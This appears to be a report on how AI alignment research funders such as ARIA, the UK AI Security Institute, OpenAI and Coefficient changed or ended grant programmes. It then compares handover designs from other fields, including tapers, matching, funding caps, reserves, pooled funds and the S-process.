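Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser in 2026, after almost three years in charge. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) explains that directors normally serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, because the agency thinks a time limit makes people bolder and more decisive. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him. Changing directors is risky for grantees when a programme depends on one person's vision, as this one did, but Ammann already knew the researchers and did not change the tooling contracts, budgets or objectives.

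The new plan came out in May. In Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the main aim is to let large numbers of AI agents produce proven software, control systems and scientific models, which would make society harder to attack or disrupt. The earlier aim was mainly to show that powerful AI should reach the world only through a gatekeeper. By May, the tooling area had committed all its money, including the added £18 million. By December, ARIA had also moved the programme from the "Mathematics for Safe AI" group of projects to "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

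This was good news for the theorists, since ARIA wanted more of what they were building. But the programme's focus has shifted from controlling advanced AI towards verifying what it produces. Someone who joined to work on control could keep their job and still leave the subfield, in the sense used in the earlier agent foundations example.

The change also left the toolkit without its planned maintainer, the new machine-learning non-profit, which will no longer be set up. Under the 2025 timetable, the teams writing the software would have finished in August or September 2027 and handed its maintenance to the non-profit, which had to have a plan for surviving without ARIA. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation and governance after the programme among the questions still to answer, and is also considering another applications call in 2027, which could help some of the people who lost out in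 2026 but would come in the programme's last year.

### Freed money and lost work

ARIA was willing to pay about £200,000 per team for a full proposal, assuming it funded five teams. It is unclear how many other teams did the same work unpaid, but if there were ten, they would have lost £2 million worth of effort, about a ninth of the £18 million award.

Dalrymple already expected to choose nobody, and ARIA had warned in April that it might make no award, so stopping the competition did not by itself free the £18 million. If the competition had continued, applicants would have finished their proposals, some would have prepared for interviews, and all of them would probably have heard on 17 November that they had lost. The early stop saved them several weeks. Its main drawback was losing the chance, less than even by Dalrymple's own estimate, that an excellent proposal would have won.

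ARIA could have avoided much more of the loss by asking the same question earlier. Dalrymple was reacting to a year of surprising models that began before the call opened in June. A review in July, when most teams had just started, would have cost ARIA very little. The April warning to applicants covered a different risk, that ARIA might not find a team it trusted. Applicants could respond to that by writing a better proposal, but no proposal could make the work worth doing if commercial AI was about to do it.

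The people named in the conditional letters may have lost more than the proposal writers. Someone who has promised to join a new organisation in January may turn down another job in September, and that loss appears in no count of grantees or redundancies. Outside funders were released from their pledges, which had depended on ARIA's commitment. A team could try to raise money for a smaller version, but it would have had to persuade those funders again.

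On balance, the cancellation looks defensible but badly timed. Spending £18 million to duplicate commercial models would have been far more wasteful than abandoning the proposals. It is harder to say whether ARIA should also have given up on the independent organisation, and it has published much less about that choice.

### The Alignment Project's missing second round

ARIA also contributed to the Alignment Project, the research fund that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched on 30 July 2025. AISI's process for choosing grantees took less work. Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, and AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025) promised an answer a week after the deadline. Only shortlisted applicants wrote a full application, with four weeks of help from an AISI researcher.

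UK AISI had more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about one in thirteen of all applicants and three in five of those who wrote a full proposal. Around 700 applicants therefore spent only the time needed to write a short form, while 41 spent several weeks on full proposals that were not funded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

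The UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the awards and a planned second round on 20 February 2026. AISI said that applications would open that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* page still listed summer in March. By August, AISI had written on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

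AISI gave no reason for the change, but it is less surprising given that the first round seems to have used up the fund. The coalition had raised £27 million, and AISI reports awarding over £27 million, so a second round would have needed new contributions from some or all of the sixteen organisations involved.

The other possible explanation is that much of the team left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* (2026) that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a new alignment non-profit. The non-profit, Resolution, launched in June with several members of the AISI team that had run the Alignment Project. The order of events fits this explanation, since the promise came in February and March, the departures in May and June, and the retreat by August. It isn't proof, because AISI may have had other reasons, and Irving praised the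 institute warmly and planned to keep advising it.

The existing grants appear to have continued, since AISI announced no cuts to them. AISI announced the awards without end dates, so outsiders can't tell when the 60 projects will start looking for money. Funding for a one-year project that began in early 2026 would run out in early 2027, and its leader might have been counting on the summer round. Grantees may also have lost some of their advisers. AISI had offered each project an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, and fewer of those researchers now work there.

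No direct successor has appeared. In May 2026, UK AISI's *Grants* page described a Challenge Fund for AI safety and security that pays up to £200,000 per project, a fifth of the Alignment Project's maximum. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees have reported on agreed milestones. A small non-profit with two months of runway may not be able to wait for the money as a university can.

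Coefficient's grant to Resolution is over four times the size of the Alignment Project's fund, so alignment theory as a whole did not lose money in 2026. But the Alignment Project paid economists, mathematicians and physicists to work on alignment without leaving their universities, whereas Resolution wants to employ 40 to 80 people itself, mostly experienced researchers. Resolution acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for people who still need close mentoring, and says only that it may make grants to others in future. The new grant therefore does little for a postdoc who had planned to apply to AISI in July, because Resolution isn't recruiting people at that stage.

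The coalition did not protect the programme either. Sixteen funders supported it, but they relied on one institute to find, judge and advise the grantees.

### Three company and foundation programmes

OpenAI opened its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants programme in December 2023 to fund outside research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Applications closed in February 2024, and the grants were to last one or two years. In May, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, which sponsored the grants, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company.

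Dissolving a team does not cancel grants that its company has agreed to pay, but it is unclear whether every grantee received the full amount or finished the planned work. Grantees did lose the group inside OpenAI that had asked for the research, who would have been the obvious people to read the results and argue for a second round.

Grant length probably made a large difference. A one-year grant from spring 2024 ended in spring 2025, a few months before the Alignment Project opened. Someone with a two-year grant could apply to AISI while OpenAI was still paying. OpenAI later put some money back into outside alignment research by contributing to the Alignment Project, but this was a new competition run by AISI.

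The AI Safety Fund shows that grantees also depend on a fund's administrator. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, first administered the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, took over in 2025 after Meridian closed. The donors were solvent and still supported the fund, but grantees had to deal with a new office for contracts, reports and payments. An administrator's closure can delay payments just as a funder's can, although the money still exists and someone only has to take charge of it. The fund now appears to be ending because its money is running out, which is how fixed-term programmes usually end.

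Coefficient's 2026 call on AI for forecasting was harder on applicants than ARIA's competition because they had already submitted their proposals. Less than three weeks after the deadline, Coefficient announced that it was winding down the whole fund. It must have been considering such a large decision while applicants were still writing, and even a short note that the fund was under review would have let them decide whether to continue. Unlike ARIA, Coefficient left open the possibility that some of the proposals would still get money.

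### Notice, promises and the next grant

| Programme | When people learned of the change | Grants already made | Where to go next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI, machine learning | Around the application deadline | First-stage grants paid for the proposals | Cybersecurity call, for those with the right skills |
| Safeguarded AI, applications | Before the second stage opened | Run to their scheduled end | A few extensions, perhaps a 2027 call |
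| Alignment Project | By August, after a promise of a summer round | No announced cuts, end dates unclear | Smaller AISI grants |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | About three months after applications closed | Unclear whether OpenAI paid all in full | Alignment Project, from July 2025 |
| AI Safety Fund | Limited budget from the start, new administrator in 2025 | Moved to the Forum | No known successor |
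| Coefficient's forecasting call | Within 18 days of the deadline | None yet from this call | A reduced number of awards |

None of these funders is known to have taken back money already granted. That is a great improvement on FTX, probably because they were solvent and had signed agreements. The losses fell on people who did not have an agreement yet: applicants, people who had promised to join them, and grantees who expected another round. A funder can therefore honour every commitment while a good part of its community loses the next year's income.

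The harm from a cancelled round also depends on what applicants had to do to enter it. The around 700 people AISI rejected had wasted little effort because AISI asked for a short form first. ARIA asked for up to 50 pages, millions of pounds in pledges and a board structure before it had decided whether it still wanted the work.

ARIA's cybersecurity projects finish in November 2027 and the whole Safeguarded AI programme ends a month later, so dozens of theorists, programmers and security researchers may be looking for money at about the same time. AISI would be an obvious place for them to apply, but it belongs to the same government department that sponsors ARIA, so a cut to that department's budget could reduce funding for both.

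## Programme designs that plan for handover

Researchers on ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme know that their funding ends in December 2027, but an end date doesn't secure support for their work afterwards. A funder that wants its community to last needs a handover, the planned transfer of a programme's costs, people or leadership to other funders or institutions. Few alignment programmes have completed one, so most of the evidence comes from older fields.

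### Four planned exits in other fields

Since 1985, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has set up Engineering Research Centers at universities, which combine research, teaching and work with companies. NSF stops funding each one after ten or eleven years. *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers* (Williams and Lewis, 2010) reports a survey of their directors. The fullest record of the MacArthur Foundation's exit from nuclear security is its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024), which covers the foundation's last three years in the field.

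The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Engineering a Foundation's Demise* (2006) describes how the Whitaker Foundation spent its whole endowment on biomedical engineering and then closed. The Sloan Foundation paid for ten years of the Deep Carbon Observatory, a network of scientists who study carbon inside the Earth. *A Decade of Discovery* is the network's own account of its work.

| | NSF centres | MacArthur | Whitaker | Sloan |
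|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | 10–11 years per centre | 1984–2023 | 1975–2006 | 2009–2019 |
| Money | At its height, over $4 million a year per centre | $130 million from 2015, including a final $30 million | $825 million | $50 million |
| Notice | From the start | Three years | Up to about ten years | From the start |
| What survived | 27 of 33 centres in 2010 | Nearly half of ten key groups found some new money | Over three times as many university departments as in 1991 | A coordinating office, at a new host |
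| How anyone knows | Survey of directors | 62 interviews, the last in July 2024 | The foundation's figures and recipients' opinions | The network's own report |

The NSF centres have the best record, though most of the survivors shrank. More than 80% of all the centres had less money than before, and the median survivor had about $2 million a year from all sources, half of what NSF alone had once provided. Of the centres that answered, 62% had lost faculty and 57% had fewer graduate students. Two of the 27 survivors had only one or two professors left. Williams and Lewis found that 23 of the 27 still did the kind of work NSF had set them up to do.

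All six closed centres came from the first four groups that NSF funded. Many directors in those groups spent their last years of NSF funding competing for a second award, but only three centres won one, and only one of those completed a second full term. Later directors saw this and looked for other funding sooner. But the older centres also had more time to fail. According to the ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year*, about 78% of 54 former centres were still running by August 2024, so around twelve had closed or changed beyond recognition. There is no comparison group, and some of the professors would probably have kept a centre going without NSF's help.

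The MacArthur evaluation rated support for the ten key groups as "good progress", its highest grade, although fewer than half had found replacement funding of any amount. Most still worried about whether they could carry on as before. The interviews ended when the programme did, so they show how the groups prepared but not whether they survived.

Whitaker looks like the most complete success. It helped create 30 university departments, and in 2000 the NIH set up an institute for biomedical imaging and bioengineering. In 2006 the new institute was due to give $270 million in grants, more than four times what Whitaker had given in its biggest years. One professor in the field guessed that the field would have taken 20 more years to get as far without Whitaker. But Whitaker picked a subject that was about to grow quickly, and nobody can say how much of the growth it caused.

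Sloan instead paid for organisation, infrastructure, data management and instruments, while the scientists raised most of their research money from others. According to the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Deep Carbon, Deep Insights into Research Funding*, they raised over $600 million, or twelve times Sloan's contribution. Many were established scientists who would have won grants anyway, so Sloan can't take credit for all of it. Still, Sloan's departure threatened the network's meetings and central office far more than its members' laboratories.

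A review halfway through the ten years advised the network to think about what came next. The Sloan Foundation (2015) then gave $300,150, or 0.6% of its total, to the Institut de Physique du Globe de Paris to lead a task force on the options. The institute ended up hosting the central office and took over a website for the network, but a website is weak evidence that a community is still working together.

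### Handing over the grantmakers

Open Philanthropy tried a different kind of handover in 2021, when it spun out its criminal justice grantmaking team. The two people who ran the programme left to start Just Impact, an independent fund and adviser to donors. *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization* announced about $50 million in support over 3.5 years, and a later grant record lists $52 million.

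When Open Philanthropy spun out Just Impact, grantees kept the people who knew their work, which an ordinary exit grant can't offer, but not necessarily the same amount of money. Open Philanthropy had given more than $130 million over the previous six years, or about $22 million a year. Its $50 million for Just Impact over 3.5 years came to about $14 million a year, so Just Impact would have needed roughly $7 million a year from other donors to keep giving at the old average. Open Philanthropy hoped that independence would attract those donors, and saw the spin-out as an experiment that it might repeat with other programmes.

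Just Impact's seed money was due to run out around 2025, close to when two other large sources of money for criminal justice reform were due to end. MacArthur, which had supplied a quarter of foundation money for the field between 2014 and 2018, was leaving it in 2025, according to Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. The Just Trust, which the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative had set up with $350 million, had a planned life of five years that would end around 2026, as Inside Philanthropy's *Over $83 Million Out the Door in Eighteen Months* reports. Each funder could have given good notice and still left its grantees looking for money in the same two years as the other funders' grantees. Funders can avoid this fairly easily by telling one another their end dates.

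### Notice and exit grants

Early notice gives people time to apply elsewhere, but many don't use it. The NSF centres knew from the start that their money would end, and more than a third still waited until the last two or three years to plan for it. From the mid-1990s, NSF required a business plan for self-sufficiency before it would renew a centre's funding in the sixth year. The ERC Association's *Graduation and Sustainability Strategies* now tells centres to start planning by year three and to have a business plan by year five.

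Grantees can also find an end date hard to believe. MacArthur had always described its last nuclear programme as time-limited, but it had funded the field under various programme names since the 1980s. When it announced its exit by email in February 2021, the head of one arms control group wasn't sure that anybody he knew had expected it. MacArthur had brought the end date forward after a review. Its staff later concluded that a funder should plan concretely for a programme's end from the start and talk about it unambiguously.

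Advance notice that funding will end can cause problems even when people believe it, because the staff with the best outside offers may leave first. A funder can limit this by promising money for named posts until a fixed date, so that the people in them know how long their salaries are safe.

Exit grants pay for an organisation's search for new funders. Karnofsky and Berger write in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that Open Philanthropy often makes them when it stops supporting organisations it has funded for a long time. On that description, a young group with a single one-year grant might not get an exit grant, though it probably has the smallest reserve.

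MacArthur's final $30 million was spread over three years, which came to $10 million a year, down from about $17 million a year between 2015 and 2020. It gave $12.8 million of the $30 million to the ten key groups and let them decide how to spend it. Flexible money is useful at this stage because a grant tied to one research project can't pay a fundraiser. *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, by MacArthur staff members Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, reports that one grantee used a multi-year award to persuade an individual donor to match it.

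MacArthur spent much of the rest on new work, including $5.5 million to bring new people into the field and $4.3 million for research that would challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence. The evaluation found that two years was too short to produce much rigorous research. A few grantees noticed that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, partly because there was little money. A funder that recruits people while it is leaving adds to the funding shortfall that its exit grants are meant to ease.

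An exit grant does not replace the reputation a grantee gains from the funder's support. Companies and state governments had been more willing to support NSF centres because NSF had chosen them, and directors listed losing that prestige among the worst parts of leaving the NSF programme. An alignment funder could at least say publicly why it is leaving and what it thought of the work.

### A $17.5 million taper

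Tapering means reducing payments in steps instead of stopping them all at once. Suppose a funder has $17.5 million for an alignment group of 20 people that costs $5 million a year. It can pay the full cost until the money runs out after 3.5 years, or it can pay 100%, 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the cost over five years. To keep the group's spending level, other donors would have to give the following amounts, in millions of dollars:

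| Year | Flat: funder pays | Flat: others pay | Taper: funder pays | Taper: others pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.00 | 0 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.00 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| Total | 17.50 | 7.50 | 17.50 | 7.50 |

Either way, the group needs $7.5 million from other donors before year six, and $5 million a year from then on. With flat payments, the need jumps from nothing to $5 million a year in the middle of year four. With the taper, it grows by $1.25 million a year, which is easier to raise because several new donors might fund a quarter of an organisation's budget, but few will fund all of it.

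The taper gives the director a deadline that can't be ignored, but it doesn't add any money. A group on flat payments that raised $1.25 million in year three, $2.5 million in year four and $3.75 million in year five could save the early donations and spend $5 million in each of the five years. Some NSF centres saved in this way, putting aside companies' membership fees for the period after NSF funding ended.

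If no other donor appears, both schedules pay for 70 person-years of work. Under the flat schedule, all 20 people lose their jobs at once. Under the taper, five leave at the start of each year from the third to the sixth, and other alignment organisations can more easily hire five people than 20. But the taper leaves the group with 15 people in year three, when the flat schedule would still fund all 20. If a new donor arrives a year late, the group will have lost five people under the taper whom flat payments would have kept.

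The first deadline also comes early, because with a funder as slow as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the director would have to apply about halfway through year two, perhaps before the group has published much. NSF waited much longer, cutting its payments only in the last two years, to about $1.4 million a year. Many directors still complained that the money stopped suddenly, and three quarters thought NSF had been too optimistic about their ability to support themselves. Yet 60% thought ten years was long enough to establish a centre.

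A taper can also leave a programme as dependent on a single funder as it was at the start. If one new funder covers the whole gap, the effective number of funders is 1.6 in year three, 2 in year four, 1.6 in year five and 1 again in year six.

### Matching and caps

The Whitaker Foundation required universities to match or nearly match its grants, hoping they would keep paying after the foundation closed. This worked best where the money bought something hard to undo, such as a building or a department. A university can't easily stop funding a department once it has hired professors and enrolled students. A match that covers a year of running costs creates no such lasting commitment, as the Long-Term Future Fund found after Open Philanthropy's six-month match in 2023.

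Matching requirements favour applicants who already have wealthy contacts. Biomedical engineering could offer universities students, patents and medical prestige. An agent foundations group has less to offer, so a strict matching rule might exclude the work that most needs a patient funder.

Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees set a cap of their own, since they aim to get only a minority of their money from any single source. If a group lets one funder supply at most a share $c$ of its income, and other donors give $X$, then the most it will accept from that funder is

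$$G = \frac{c}{1-c}\,X$$

At a cap of 50%, each extra $1 from another donor lets the group accept $1 more from Good Ventures. Coefficient calls this an implicit match, and it has also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches. At a cap of 40%, each extra $1 from another donor lets the group accept only 67 cents more.

The match brings the group extra money only if Good Ventures wants to give more and the cap prevents it. The field as a whole gains less because, as with the 2023 match, the matching dollar would probably have gone to similar work anyway.

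When an outside donor leaves, a cap also reduces how much a group can accept from its main funder. Suppose the group from the earlier runway example, which spends $4 million a year, gets $2 million from Good Ventures and $2 million from others. If one of the others withdraws $500,000, the group must also refuse $500,000 from Good Ventures to stay at 50%, so it loses $1 million in total. A sensible rule would let the share rise above the cap for a year or so while the group looks for a replacement.

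The cap does make the larger danger more manageable. With a $2 million reserve, that group could survive for a year after losing Good Ventures, compared with 7.5 months if Good Ventures had supplied 80% of its funding. This only works if the group also counts Moskovitz's gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons towards the cap.

A new group with an unusual agenda may have no other donors, so a 50% cap on one funder's share of its budget would prevent it from accepting any money from that funder. Caps suit organisations that several funders already know.

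### Reserves, endowments and permanent posts

A reserve is the simplest protection, but someone has to pay for it. Funders often prefer their money to be spent on current work, and other donors may think that a group with two years' spending in the bank doesn't need their money. A funder can help by letting grantees carry unspent money forward and by including a contribution to reserves in each grant.

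An endowment is a reserve large enough that a group can spend only the investment return and keep the principal. At a return of 4% a year after inflation, $17.5 million yields $700,000 a year, enough for nearly three researchers at $250,000 each. Spent directly, the same money would employ 20 people for 3.5 years. The endowment would take 25 years to pay for as much work, which anyone who expects AI to surpass human researchers within a few years will think far too slow. An endowment could make sense for one or two posts that preserve a community's knowledge. One MacArthur grantee asked to use its last award this way, to endow a nuclear policy fellowship.

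Endowments can also keep a subject going after it stops being useful. Whitaker's founder disliked bureaucracy and wanted his foundation to spend everything within 40 years of his death, partly so that it couldn't drift away from his wishes. Its directors also thought that spending quickly would do more for a young field. As the closing date approached, they moved its money from shares to corporate bonds and then to US government bonds, so that a market crash wouldn't force them to cancel planned grants. A philanthropist whose wealth is mostly in AI shares could do the same with money promised to alignment groups.

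The university pays the salary of a permanent post from its ordinary income, an advantage that neither a reserve nor an endowment gives. Whitaker spent $275 million in its last 15 years on young researchers' work, and it supported new departments where they could apply for jobs. Some people in the field still worried that it had trained more researchers than employers wanted. Whitaker's president admitted to occasional worries but pointed to new grants from other funders, and his staff cited a forecast of 31% job growth through 2012.

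This problem could be worse in alignment. Training programmes can add hundreds of people in a year, while a university department may hire one professor. A funder that pays for 50 new PhD students but no posts for them afterwards mostly delays their job search by a few years.

A permanent post also protects the person more than the research subject. A professor hired to study agent foundations may turn to language models, and a university may replace a retiring professor with someone from another field. Universities can also break their promises to centres. One director blamed a closure partly on a university's failure to share royalties from the centre's spin-off companies as it had committed to do. Centres that lasted tended to have degree courses that their universities valued, a group of professors who wanted the centre to continue, and $50,000 to $1 million a year in transition money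 from the university.

### Pooled rounds and the S-process

In a pooled fund, several donors combine their money and a single team chooses the grants. Open Philanthropy's Lead Exposure Action Fund, which fights lead poisoning in poorer countries, raised $104 million to spend over four years. It has at least seven supporters, including the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy says that its staff can make decisions quickly and grantees don't have to raise money from many sources, though recruiting the donors takes more work at the start.

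Grantees of a pooled fund may hardly notice if one donor leaves, but they lose every donor at once if the fund closes. The Alignment Project's coalition had this weakness. The Digital Sentience Consortium did somewhat better because Longview could run a second call alone.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses a method called the S-process, short for "simulation process", which keeps both the evaluators' opinions and the donors' money separate for longer. Lightcone Commons has adopted it for its quarterly rounds. In outline, it has five steps:

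1. Several evaluators read the applications. Each enters a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the first dollars would be and how quickly extra money would become less useful.
2. The evaluators discuss the applications and adjust their curves.
3. Each donor enters similar curves for the evaluators, showing how much money the donor would trust each of them to direct.
4. A program simulates the evaluators taking turns to spend small amounts. Each amount goes wherever that evaluator thinks it would do most good, given what the others have already spent.
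5. The donors look at the resulting recommendations and decide what to pay.

The method favours applicants whom at least one evaluator likes very much. Suppose a donor has $1.5 million and trusts three evaluators equally, and four groups each want $500,000. The evaluators score them out of ten:

| Group | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
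| Language model experiments | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Training course | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5.0 |
| Security research | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

A committee that ranked the groups by average score would reject agent foundations. In a simplified S-process, where each evaluator directs $500,000, evaluator A would fund agent foundations, B the experiments and C the training course. Security research would get nothing, although everyone thought it was fairly good.

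This is valuable for starting a neglected agenda, but less so for sustaining one. Suppose that one potential evaluator in ten thinks as A does, and a fund picks six at random for each yearly round. The group has a 47% chance of finding at least one supporter in a given year, but only a 10% chance of doing so three years running. Quarterly rounds would raise the chance of succeeding at least once in a year to 92%, if the fund picked new evaluators each time and let rejected groups reapply. Multi-year grants would also help, since a group that had won once would not need to find another supporter so soon.

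The S-process also can't create independent donors. If Moskovitz had dropped out of SFF's main 2026 round, the applications, evaluators and scores would have remained, and Tallinn could have used them to decide what to save. That would have spared everyone months of work, but the round would still have been 46% smaller.

### Whether the search for money changes the research

The main objection to planning an early handover is that the organisation may survive but abandon its research agenda. A group that must find new donors in its second year has a strong reason to propose work that donors already like, which in alignment usually means experiments on current language models. Even if the original funding tapers off exactly as planned, a theory group might switch to empirical work to survive.

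The experience of the NSF centres supports this objection. Most reported more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on industry. Companies said they valued basic research but mostly wouldn't pay for it, and directors had less time for research because they were raising money. Two thirds of the surviving centres said the transition had harmed teamwork and collaboration between departments. Williams and Lewis also describe a 2000 study by the research institute SRI International, which suggested that strong industrial support could make a centre less likely to keep its original character.

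Most of the ten centres that Williams and Lewis judged most successful made little or no change to their mission, and eight of the ten had planned to continue as the same kind of centre. Of the eight that struggled most, five had planned to become something different. One centre pursued contract work, found it unproductive, returned to what it was good at and recovered.

The causation could be reversed, since a strong centre can stay as it is while a weak one may have to take whatever work it can get. The finding is still useful evidence against the idea that a group must follow fashion to survive. It may not apply to agent foundations, because even the most theoretical engineering centre had companies that might one day use its results.

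The Deep Carbon Observatory avoided some of this pressure because Sloan paid for what other funders neglected. But its members depended from the beginning on national science agencies for research money, so they could only do research that somebody else would support. Sloan's design suits a field whose members can already win ordinary grants but lack a reason to work together. The design would fail in the first year in a field where the research had no other funder.

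A departing funder can reduce the drift by choosing what it stops paying for first. Suppose 15 of the 20 people in the taper example run experiments on language models, at $3.75 million a year, and five work on theory, at $1.25 million. If the funder cuts every team by a quarter in year three, the theorists need new donors immediately. If it assigns its remaining money to theory first, other donors only have to support the experiments, which they are more likely to want to fund. In year five, its last $1.25 million still covers all five theorists.

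The director would have to resist moving people to the better-funded team, and the funder would need to put the arrangement in the grant agreement. The theorists would still need a new funder in year six, but they would have had five years instead of two to produce results.
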